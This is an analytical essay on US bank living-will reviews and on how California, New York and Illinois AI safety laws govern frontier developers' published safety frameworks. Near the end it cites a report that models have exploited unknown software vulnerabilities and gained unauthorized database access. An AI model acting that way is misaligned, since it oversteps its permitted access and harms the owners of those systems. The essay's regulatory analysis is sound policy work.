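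Wells Fargo's case helps a little to separate the effect of instructions from the effect of threats. The bank had received both in April and still did not do enough. It succeeded after the agencies had carried out part of the threat and set a date for the next part. But the December letter had also told it more about what was missing, so its success cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Better plans or a softer review?

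The agencies jointly rejected five plans in April 2016 and have rejected none of the full or targeted plans that the eight largest banks have filed since. The plans may have improved, or the agencies may have become easier to satisfy.

The first improvement was almost certainly real, because the agencies are very unlikely to have relaxed their standards. They passed four of the five banks only eight months after failing them, before the change of administration in January 2017, and they judged the plans against a written list of demands. In the same announcement, they penalized the fifth bank.

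PwC found that the 2017 plans also covered the banks' financial models in much more depth and described new capabilities, such as producing daily cash flows for each material entity under varying conditions. However, PwC based this only on the banks' own public descriptions of their work.

Later reviews were in some ways harder. After the 2021 plans, the agencies promised to expand their testing, and in the next round the number of banks with shortcomings rose from one to four. The number probably rose because the agencies looked more closely, rather than because three more banks had become worse at handling derivatives. A low count can therefore also reflect how little the agencies tested.

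The 2021 and 2025 rounds had the fewest shortcomings, but banks filed shorter, targeted plans in those years. This can explain only part of the difference, because targeted plans still cover capital and liquidity, and the agencies tested banks in those rounds as well. The full plans due in 2027 will make a better comparison with those of 2023.

Citigroup is the best evidence that the agencies became more lenient. They jointly rejected Wells Fargo's plan because shortcomings from 2014 were still unresolved less than two years later. Citigroup's data shortcoming has stayed open for more than three years, and the agencies have not raised it to a deficiency. They can answer that Citigroup was making progress under a separate order, though a bank that had read the 2016 letters would have expected less patience.

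The standard for estimates may also have changed. In 2016, regulators jointly classified inadequate estimates of cash needs as deficiencies at three banks. In 2024, the Federal Reserve called Citigroup's materially inaccurate estimates only a shortcoming. The cases differ in that JPMorgan lacked an appropriate model in 2016, while Citigroup had one that broke down under new assumptions. In both cases, directors could not rely on the estimates when deciding when to file for bankruptcy.

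The way the agencies closed Citigroup's derivatives shortcoming also leaves some doubt. They found the problem with their own test, but relied on the 2025 plan and on reports from the bank's risk management and internal audit departments to decide that it was fixed. Those departments are independent of the traders, but they are still part of Citigroup. The agencies' letter describes the separate test of how the bank would handle a shortage of money, but doesn't mention a repeat of the original derivatives exercise.

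By 2026 regulators were also criticizing the living-will process itself. They may have become more lenient, but the criticism does not prove that they passed a plan they would once have failed.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to produce. The agencies could give a bank the same test in successive rounds and publish whether its errors got smaller. They could also ask reviewers who don't know the filing dates to grade old and new plans against the 2016 criteria. If the new plans scored no better, the agencies' standards must have changed.

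Outside auditors could check the records of each review. They would need to compare the staff's recommendations with the boards' decisions, and count the staff's tests and hours. If staff had kept recommending deficiency findings while the boards downgraded them, that would point to leniency. If staff had tested more and found fewer deficiencies, the banks would deserve most of the credit. GAO did something similar for its 2016 report, so auditors can do this without publishing the plans.

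## Did the plans make large banks easier to wind down?

The largest US banks are probably easier to wind down than they were when they filed their first living wills in 2012. They have moved cash, rewritten contracts and reorganized subsidiaries in ways that should help. But none of these eight banks has failed since then, so none of their plans has been used. The closest test came in 2023, when Credit Suisse got into trouble. The Swiss authorities had a plan they considered ready but chose not to use it.

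### What changed, and what caused it

Living wills were one of several pressures on large banks after 2008, and they contributed more to some changes than to others. The middle column below is a rough judgment.

| Change | Role of living wills | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Service contracts that continue if the parent goes bankrupt | Large | Few |
| Cash placed in subsidiaries; binding support contracts | Large | General liquidity rules |
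| Simpler legal structures | Moderate | Mergers and cost cutting |
| Pauses on closing out derivatives | Moderate | An industry protocol and separate rules |
| Long-term debt at the parent that can absorb losses | Small | A separate Federal Reserve rule |

The case for crediting living wills is strongest where a bank made a change soon after the agencies asked and had little other reason to. In an ordinary year, a bank gets almost no benefit from a provision that keeps a supplier contract in force if its parent goes bankrupt. JPMorgan's secured support contract also has little benefit in an ordinary year, although the bank was already working on one before the agencies rejected its plan.

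The usual strategy depends on loss-absorbing debt, which the Federal Reserve requires the largest banks to have under a rule separate from the living-will requirement. Regulators also wrote separate rules on pausing the termination of derivatives contracts, after the industry had agreed on its protocol. But the agencies' 2014 letters had already pressed banks to change those contracts, so living wills helped bring about the pauses.

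Simpler structures are the hardest change to attribute to living wills. Wells Fargo closed more than 1,200 companies, but that count starts with its takeover of Wachovia, before Congress required any plans. A merged bank would have closed many duplicate companies anyway.

Even where the cause of a change is clear, the change may not work as intended. An examiner can confirm from a contract's terms that it survives the parent's bankruptcy, but only a real bankruptcy would show whether suppliers honor it, whether creditors challenge the parent's support payments, and whether directors act when a trigger is reached.

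### Silicon Valley Bank's plan

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, had filed a plan under an FDIC rule that requires large insured banks to explain how the FDIC could deal with them if they failed. That plan covered only the bank, which the FDIC would take over. It was not a section 165(d) living will, which covers the whole group and the parent's bankruptcy. SVB had about $200 billion in assets, below the general threshold of $250 billion for living wills.

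Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) filed its first insured-bank plan in 2022, after its assets passed $100 billion. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the plan's public section, where SVB offered the FDIC several options, including selling the bank whole or in parts. SVB believed the plan would allow an "efficient and orderly resolution".

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced it needed to raise funds to cover billions of dollars in losses. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, and more than 40% of its assets were securities it meant to hold to maturity, many of which had lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. By that Sunday, the government had promised to protect all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, including deposits above the insurance limit. The same day, the Federal Reserve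 opened an emergency lending program for the whole banking system.

The FDIC moved SVB's deposits into a bridge bank and later sold much of the business to First-Citizens Bank. The sale was broadly similar to one of the options in SVB's plan, but regulators relied on the guarantee and the lending program, not the plan, to stop the panic. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, while in most years the fund loses about $1 billion or less.

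The FDIC could hardly have relied on the plan, because it had not finished its first review of the plans it received in December 2022. Edgens argues in *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork* that the FDIC's main problem was its own lack of preparation. She cites a December 2024 report by the FDIC's inspector general, which found that the agency was not ready for a large regional bank to fail. Officials had not worked out how many staff and contractors they would need. Two divisions had overlapping roles, and nobody was sure which of at least two computing departments would run a failed bank's systems.

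Edgens works for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and she suspects that the FDIC had collected too much information to use. She may be partly right, but the FDIC had received the plans only about three months earlier, and it might have read them in time with more staff or better organization.

SVB had no section 165(d) plan for regulators to carry out. They could have used the Orderly Liquidation Authority only on SVB's parent, because it excludes insured banks, as Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explains. Zhang therefore overstates what regulators could have done when the same article calls SVB a "perfect opportunity" to use the Dodd-Frank tools. Like SVB, Signature and First Republic, which failed later that spring, were not among the eight largest banks. The US failures of 2023 are therefore better evidence about the FDIC's readiness than about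 living wills.

### The plan that Switzerland set aside

Credit Suisse is a much better comparison. It was a global bank with a single-point-of-entry strategy, which most of the largest US banks also use. The main difference is that Swiss regulators, not a bankruptcy court, would have carried it out. About a year before the bank collapsed, the Swiss regulator FINMA approved its emergency plans and called them "effective and ready to implement", as Zhang recounts. Some work on valuation and restructuring remained.

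When customers lost confidence in March 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to take over Credit Suisse. The central bank supplied $108 billion in liquidity, and the government agreed to bear up to about $10 billion of UBS's losses. The authorities wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds and did not let its shareholders vote on the deal.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later found that Swiss officials could have carried out the planned resolution. They preferred the merger because it offered immediate certainty. They worried that imposing losses on shareholders and bondholders would spread the trouble, that customers might not trust a recapitalized Credit Suisse, and that the procedure might go wrong.

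A more detailed plan could have reduced only some of these worries, because a bank can prepare and practice the legal steps but cannot know in advance whether its customers will come back on Monday morning.

There is also little sign that the plan helped the authorities bargain with UBS, though a workable plan might be expected to let a government threaten to walk away from a buyer. Zhang describes UBS asking for liquidity, protection against losses, less debt at Credit Suisse and relief from its legal liabilities, and the authorities agreeing each time. Perhaps UBS did not believe the authorities would use the plan.

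The United States might not be able to arrange a sale like the Swiss one. JPMorgan had more than $3.6 trillion in assets when SVB failed, and few institutions could buy a bank of that size. If JPMorgan failed, US regulators would be more likely to need its plan than the Swiss were to need theirs, and they would have more to lose if the plan went wrong.

### Would a plan help in a panic?

Zhang argues that living wills are the wrong tool for a system-wide crisis. Each living will deals with one bank, but in a panic people doubt many banks at once, and a good plan for one bank does not reassure the customers of the others. He cites three episodes. In 1933 the government closed every bank, examined them before reopening them, and created deposit insurance. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had the most success with lending programs that supported whole markets. In 2023 it again offered loans to the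 entire banking system.

He also doubts that regulators would use an untested procedure even when it suited the problem. In the first days of a crisis, they cannot tell whether one bank's trouble will spread, and a wrong guess could put millions of people out of work. Wealthy depositors and investors are also publicly demanding a rescue. Officials therefore choose a bailout because it has worked before.

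The Credit Suisse case supports Zhang's second argument. He considers the bank's trouble isolated, and the authorities had prepared for exactly that kind of failure, yet they still chose a rescue. The case gives weaker support to his first argument, because he thinks a single-firm tool should work when a failure is isolated.

One of his historical objections is weaker. He notes that before 1933, it took about six years to wind up a failed bank, and depositors recovered only part of their money. Under the usual strategy today, the parent goes bankrupt and the bank stays open, so depositors would not have to wait for the bankruptcy court if the parent had given the bank enough support in time.

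The better reply to Zhang is that a living will could help before a panic begins. People have less reason to run from other banks if the first failing bank keeps making payments and lending. Zhang accepts part of this in a shorter account, *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, allowing that the Dodd-Frank tools could work in isolated failures such as those of the bank Continental Illinois in 1984 and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

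Those are awkward examples, because in both cases others put in new money. Regulators protected all of Continental Illinois's depositors and creditors, and fourteen firms invested $3.6 billion in Long-Term Capital Management. The failure of Herstatt Bank in 1974, which Zhang discusses in the longer article, is a more convincing example. German regulators closed Herstatt in the middle of the working day, after it had received currency from its trading partners and before it had paid them. Although it was only the 35th largest bank in Germany, banks elsewhere then held back their own payments. A plan can settle details such as when to close a bank, and fixing that time in advance might have prevented much of the damage.

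Some of the preparation would be useful even if regulators abandoned the bank's strategy. They would need to know which computer systems a subsidiary depends on, where the group keeps its cash and which securities it has pledged. The FDIC expects to draw on data and models from living wills if it ever uses the Orderly Liquidation Authority, and a buyer would want much of the same information.

Zhang wants regulators to practice using the Dodd-Frank tools on firms whose failure would be less dangerous. He proposes that Congress lower the threshold for the tools from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. He compares this with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The Fed took nine months to set up six programs during the 2007–2008 crisis, but launched thirteen in two months during the Covid-19 pandemic, when its staff already had a model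 to follow.

The comparison is encouraging, but regulators cannot plan when a bank will fail. No US bank failed in 2021 or 2022, so even a much lower threshold might give them little practice. Zhang himself thinks Congress is unlikely to make the change.

### What the plans cost

The best available cost figures date from a 2016 GAO report, cited by Zhang, that covered the first three years of filings. A company spent between 55,000 and about 1 million hours a year on its plan, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million. Fees to outside lawyers and consultants reached $25 million. The FDIC spent more than $3 million a year on its reviews, and the Federal Reserve assigned 144 staff to the work in 2015.

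The lowest figures for hours and cost probably come from different companies, since 55,000 hours for $500,000 would be about $9 an hour. Costs may have fallen since then, because a bank can reuse much of its previous plan and now files less often, but the agencies have also demanded new systems and tests.

If each of the eight largest banks spent $105 million a year, the highest figure in GAO's report, together they would spend $840 million a year. It would take them about 24 years to spend as much as the deposit insurance fund lost on SVB. The plans could therefore be worth their cost even if they prevented only one loss of that size in 24 years, though this calculation doesn't show whether they would prevent one.

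Some scholars hoped that managers would simplify their banks to save money on the plans, since a complicated bank needs a longer and more expensive one. Zhang accepts that this effect probably exists but considers it tiny. A bank's tenth plan costs less to prepare than its first, and he thinks banks will take the threat of a "not credible" finding less seriously after seeing regulators disregard plans in 2023.

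This argument leaves out the more direct effect of living wills, which is that regulators tell banks what to change. JPMorgan set up its new holding company after the agencies suggested one, not to shorten its paperwork.

### Looking for an effect in borrowing costs

Investors' behavior could be better evidence than anything in a bank's own plan. If lenders believe that they will bear the losses when a bank fails, rather than taxpayers, they should charge its parent company more to borrow. Economists can test this by comparing borrowing costs at banks that file living wills with those at similar banks that don't, before and after the requirement began.

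Any such comparison has to account for the other reforms, which applied to many of the same banks in the same years. Higher capital requirements make a bank safer, which should lower its borrowing costs, while a weaker expectation of rescue should raise them. The two effects could roughly cancel out, leaving borrowing costs almost unchanged even if both reforms had large effects.

The April 2016 letters offer a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the general rules stayed the same for both the five banks whose plans were jointly rejected and the other three. But if investors then charged the five more to borrow, they might have been worried about penalties on those banks rather than the loss of a bailout. Eight banks are also too few for much confidence in the result.

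Zhang believes that investors still expect rescues, but he infers this mainly from what governments did in 2023. That is good evidence of how officials behave in a crisis, but the prices investors demand are more direct evidence of what they believe.

### The regulators' own doubts

By 2026 several US regulators were openly questioning the plans. So far they have focused on the FDIC's insured-bank plans, the kind SVB filed. The FDIC expanded the requirements for those plans in 2024, after the failures, but began loosening them in April 2025 under Travis Hill, then its acting chairman. It waived content that called for "speculative analysis" or had little value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026).

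In American Banker's *FDIC narrows bank resolution plan requirements*, Hill called the 2023 bank failures a reminder of how "costly and damaging" a bridge bank can be. He wanted the FDIC to be able to sell a failed bank at a lower cost, so the agency planned to test whether banks could quickly fill a virtual data room for bidders. *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed to move away from long narratives written by the banks and toward rapid access to operational data.

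On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a new rule for insured banks' resolution plans. The rule would raise the asset threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion and exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). It would also remove more than half of the required content, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Banks would supply operational information instead of a strategy or an analysis of how their failure would affect others.

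The FDIC also proposed including a "resolution readiness adjustment" in large banks' deposit insurance premiums (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Depending on the final design, this could give banks a regular financial reason to prepare, whereas penalties for bad living wills have applied only once. Comments on both proposals were due by August 31, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026).

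Neither proposal changes the requirements for section 165(d) living wills, but those may change next. When the agencies released their clean results for the eight largest banks in May 2026, Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC expected to discuss "reconsidering elements" of the living will process with the Federal Reserve. He wanted to remove requirements whose benefits did not justify their burdens.

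Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, went further and abstained from the May vote on the letters. He found them "relatively benign" but called the process behind them "extralegal" because he thought regulators had imposed binding requirements without first asking for public comment. ABA Banking Journal reported that he was skeptical of the exercise's value and wanted more time between plans.

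Gould objected to the capital and liquidity tests, including RLAP and RLEN. He also objected to newer demands for "assurance frameworks", through which a bank tests and reports on its own capabilities, and "contingency strategies" for when a bank has much less money than its plan requires. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Comptroller Calls Resolution Plan Requirements an "Extralegal" Process*, he complained that regulators first asked for planning, then for capabilities as well, and then for assurance that the capabilities worked.

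His legal objection is stronger for the assurance frameworks than for the capital and liquidity tests. The tests went through public comment as part of the 2019 guidance, but the agencies introduced the frameworks in their 2024 feedback letters, and banks had no similar chance to object.

Gould also doubts that detailed contingency plans would be useful, because a real failure would probably depart from any plan. In his statement on the June proposal (OCC, 2026), he argued that the FDIC should spend its resources on rebuilding its ability to handle failures rather than on a "compliance exercise".

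The agencies had already become less demanding. The law firm Moore & Van Allen found their May 2026 letters much less prescriptive than earlier ones. In 2024, for example, the agencies had asked for a better analysis of the approvals banks would need from foreign regulators. In 2026, they gave most of the eight banks only two broad tasks for 2027: to keep improving their assurance frameworks and contingency strategies, and to adapt their plans to changes in markets and in their own businesses. The firm expected the agencies to compare banks with one another less and rely more on each bank's managers, but it did not expect them to retreat entirely.

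Broader instructions could lead banks to complain again, as they did before 2016, that they cannot tell what regulators want. The largest banks now have a decade of guidance and letters, so they are unlikely to be as confused as before, but a bank filing for the first time has less experience to draw on.

### The case for keeping detailed review

Hill's changes make more sense for insured-bank plans than they would for living wills. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC takes charge and chooses the strategy, so it needs accurate data and a list of likely buyers more than it needs the bank's opinion of its options. Under a living will, the bank's own directors have to act in time, so they must work out in advance what will trigger action, even if the bank's data is in good order.

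Relying more on banks' own checks is also risky. Regulators ran their own test at Citigroup and found errors that the bank's internal controls had not prevented. They might have learned much less if they had only asked whether the bank had tested its systems.

Gould is right that a real failure will differ from the plan. That is a good reason to cut long descriptions of a single imagined crisis, and to keep testing whether banks can cope with a different one. A bank that can produce reliable new estimates within days is better prepared than one with a longer document. The agencies seem to agree, since they told the eight banks to expect more of these tests after the banks file their plans in 2027.

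The FDIC's experience with SVB supports part of Gould's argument about resources. A plan is of little use to a regulator that has not read it, and the FDIC needed people who knew how to run and sell a failed bank. But review and execution need not compete for staff as much as he implies. Staff who have spent months tracing a bank's cash, contracts and computer systems would be well placed to help if that bank failed.

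## Can a regulator reject a vague AI safety framework today?

The Federal Reserve and FDIC can find a living will "not credible" even if the bank has broken no promise in it. No official in California, New York or Illinois clearly has that power over an AI safety framework. All three states require the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and their attorneys general can seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't. They can probably also seek a penalty from a developer whose framework leaves out a required topic. But if a framework covers every topic in vague terms, the states have a much weaker case, and none of the three laws expressly lets an official send it back for a rewrite.

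### What the three states require

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of it also takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

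The laws have nearly the same scope. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

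All three laws require the developer's framework to cover the same ten topics. It must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors and recognized standards, its protection of unreleased models against theft, its response to incidents, and the risks of internal use. Finally, it must describe how the developer updates the framework and makes sure its staff carry it out.

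The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act as passed, and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, it uses the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
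|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same topics | Same as California |
| Test of adequacy | None, only the list of topics | None, but the description must be detailed | None, only the list of topics |
| Who reads the framework | The public; no agency has the job of reviewing it | The public; a new state office may require copies | The public; an independent auditor every year |
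| Power to order a rewrite | None stated | None stated, but the office can make rules | None stated; the auditor can recommend improvements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

California and New York require frameworks that cover the same topics, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks "identical". However, only New York requires the developer to describe the topics "in detail", which could matter a great deal to a regulator faced with a vague framework.

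### Breaking a framework and rejecting one

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the developer then releases one without testing it. An attorney general can prove the violation by comparing the promise with the company's records, without judging whether the promise was a good one.

Suppose a framework promises only to "consider biological risks where appropriate". The developer could keep that promise while doing almost nothing. To object, an official would have to judge the framework itself inadequate. Bank regulators made that kind of judgment about JPMorgan's living will in 2016, when they told the bank that the plan's triggers did not lead to specific actions.

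All three state laws allow penalties for failing to follow a framework and for failing to publish a "compliant document". The second penalty would apply to a framework that omitted cybersecurity altogether. This resembles the old completeness check on living wills, but the state laws do not provide for any further judgment of whether the framework would work.

The consequences also differ from those a bank faces when regulators reject its plan. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to sue the developer and can recover up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. SB 53 does not provide for a court order requiring the developer to rewrite its framework, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general might find another way to seek such an order.

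### Is an empty framework a "compliant document"?

California's attorney general would have a reasonable argument against a framework with almost no content. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and a page of assurances arguably contains no protocols. The developer must also describe *how* it approaches each topic, and a promise of "suitable thresholds" does not explain how the company chooses them.

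Other parts of the act support this reading. The legislature found that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public, and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". It also told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

The developer would reply that "approaches" is a loose word. If the company decides case by case, an honest description of its approach would say so. The legislature could have required measurable thresholds or "adequate" safeguards but required neither. The act leaves even the number of thresholds to the developer.

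The attorney general would probably win a case over a nearly blank framework but could easily lose one over a framework with several pages on every topic and no firm commitments. Large companies with good lawyers are much more likely to write the second kind.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. That could apply to a company that promises "strong safeguards" while knowing it has none. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and vaguer statements are harder to prove false.

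Someone would have to notice the problem before any of these arguments could reach a court, and SB 53 gives no California agency the job of reviewing frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from internal use. The act lets it make rules about incident reporting, but not about what a framework must contain.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

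California has since moved toward outside checks. At a conference in February 2026, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted that audits, which an earlier bill of his had included, might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Governor Newsom has already signed two bills that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. The audits can assess whether a system complies with state law, which should help to expose broken promises. But SB 53 contains no test of adequacy that auditors could apply to a framework.

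### New York's new office

Of the three states, New York comes closest to having a regulator that could demand more detail. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The office was still unnamed when the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* described it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that under the final version of the act, the office rather than the attorney general oversees the law and receives developers' reports.

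DFS is used to supervising companies that write their own risk policies, though it took no part in the joint reviews of living wills. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and suggests that it may seek a similar role in AI.

The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the act lets the office make rules. The act specifically mentions a rule requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. The office could also try to define "in detail", for example by requiring every threshold to come with a named test, a result that counts as crossing it, and the action that follows.

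A rule like that would serve some of the same purposes as the 2016 guidance to banks, and it would be binding. If a developer ignored it, the document it published would be noncompliant, and the attorney general could sue. The office should also be able to afford expert staff, because the act makes large developers pay the office's costs.

Developers could challenge the rule in court. The legislature required detail but set no standard for how good a framework must be, so a company might argue that the office was inventing one. The office would have a strong answer if its rule covered only how fully a developer must explain its thresholds, and a weaker one if the rule dictated where to set them.

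The office also can't penalize a developer for a bad framework on its own. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's owners and contacts, but only the attorney general can seek penalties over the framework. An office that found a framework too vague would have to persuade the attorney general to act, much as the FDIC needed the Federal Reserve's agreement in 2014.

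The federal government may also be an obstacle. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm thought the New York and California laws could both conflict with that effort. An ambitious rule from the new office would be a more obvious target than a list of topics.

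### What auditors in Illinois can do

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

Under the engrossed bill, the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including text redacted from published documents. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

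The auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, which include following the framework. A developer that promised "appropriate" safeguards and held a meeting to decide what was appropriate could therefore receive a clean report. The auditor would not be required to say whether the safeguards were strong enough.

Even so, audits could make frameworks more specific. A careful auditor might refuse to certify compliance with a promise that is too vague to check, which would give the company's managers a reason to write clearer promises. But the managers also choose the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired may be reluctant to object to vague wording.

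State officials would see less than the auditor. The bill gives the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency access to a redacted audit report, whereas the Federal Reserve and FDIC read each bank's full plan and tested the bank themselves. Illinois would get a better check on whether developers keep their commitments, but there would still be nobody clearly responsible for deciding whether those commitments are adequate.

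### The European Union

European regulators have more room to act on a weak framework. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so their duty goes beyond keeping their own promises. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, generally with measurable tiers of risk, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can request changes to bring a provider into compliance, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could treat a vague framework as evidence that the provider was not managing its risks, although the act has no formal equivalent of a "not credible" finding.

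### How an adherence duty can reward vagueness

An adherence duty exposes developers to penalties for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers each have a new model that could help someone make a chemical weapon. One has promised not to release such a model until its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests in testing, but releases it when they block only 97%. The other has promised "appropriate safeguards" and releases its model with safeguards that block 60%.

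The first developer has clearly broken its framework, though its model is much safer. To penalize the second, the attorney general would have to prove that 60% was not "appropriate", and the company would bring its own experts to say that it was. Because the vaguer wording is harder to enforce, the first developer's lawyers may well suggest replacing "99%" with "appropriate" at the next annual review.

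None of the three laws would prevent that change. A developer that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. The developer can therefore avoid a demanding commitment by rewriting it before the deadline for meeting it.

The effect may be modest. A $1 million penalty is small for these companies, so they may not redraft much to avoid it, although news that a developer had broken its own safety rules could cost it far more than the fine. The duty to publish a justification also makes any weakening of the framework visible to customers, journalists and legislators.

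SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no promise. These employees are the most likely to know when there are weak safeguards behind a vague framework.

Developers also need precise rules for their own use. Staff preparing a release have to know which test results would stop it, much as a bank's directors have to know when to file for bankruptcy. But a company could keep the precise rules in an internal manual and publish looser ones. Its practice might then be sound even though it was legally bound only by the looser rules, and outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from a company with no precise rules.

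### Have the laws made frameworks vaguer?

The incentives described above are not evidence that developers have acted on them. Wiener himself said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in effect for little more than a month.

The obvious test is to compare a developer's framework from before January 2026 with a later one. A reader could count whether fewer commitments name a measurement, a level, a responsible person and an action. Dropped commitments would need a separate count, because openly abandoning a pledge makes a policy weaker but not necessarily vaguer. The adherence duty might explain either change.

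Even a clear fall would not show that the law caused it, because AI changed quickly in the same period. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to databases. A developer might rewrite its thresholds because its old tests had stopped working, or because a competitor had released a similar model with fewer precautions.

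Comparing commitments that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't would be more useful than comparing states. The same few companies operate in all the states, and Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have in effect set a national standard. Many developers also publish policies on less severe harms, such as fraud. If their promises on catastrophic risk became vaguer after January 2026 while their promises on fraud stayed the same, the adherence duty would be a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in safety.

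Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue could provide another comparison, since they don't have to publish a framework. There are probably too few of them to prove much, and those that publish one voluntarily may be unusually committed to safety.

Another limit of grading published frameworks is that it would measure only the text. A developer could raise its score by adding numerical targets that it had deliberately made easy to meet.

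### The case for flexible wording

Vague wording can also reflect honest uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly which test result shows that a model would help a terrorist in practice. A developer that sets a numerical threshold too early may set it too low and hold back a model that would have helped defenders find and fix software flaws. It may also set the threshold too high, and staff may then treat a score just below it as permission to release the model, even when other evidence worries them.

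Much of the reasoning behind the state laws reflects what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 responds by letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and by having public bodies verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

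California's legislators faced the same problem when they decided which models to cover. They chose an exact figure, 10^26 operations, while acknowledging that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. They therefore told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. A developer could likewise commit to a number for each of its own thresholds now and set a date for reconsidering it.

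As with the banks, uncertainty excuses some gaps in a framework better than others. A developer may not know what score on a biology test should stop a release, but it knows which tests it plans to run, who will read the results and whether that person can delay the launch.

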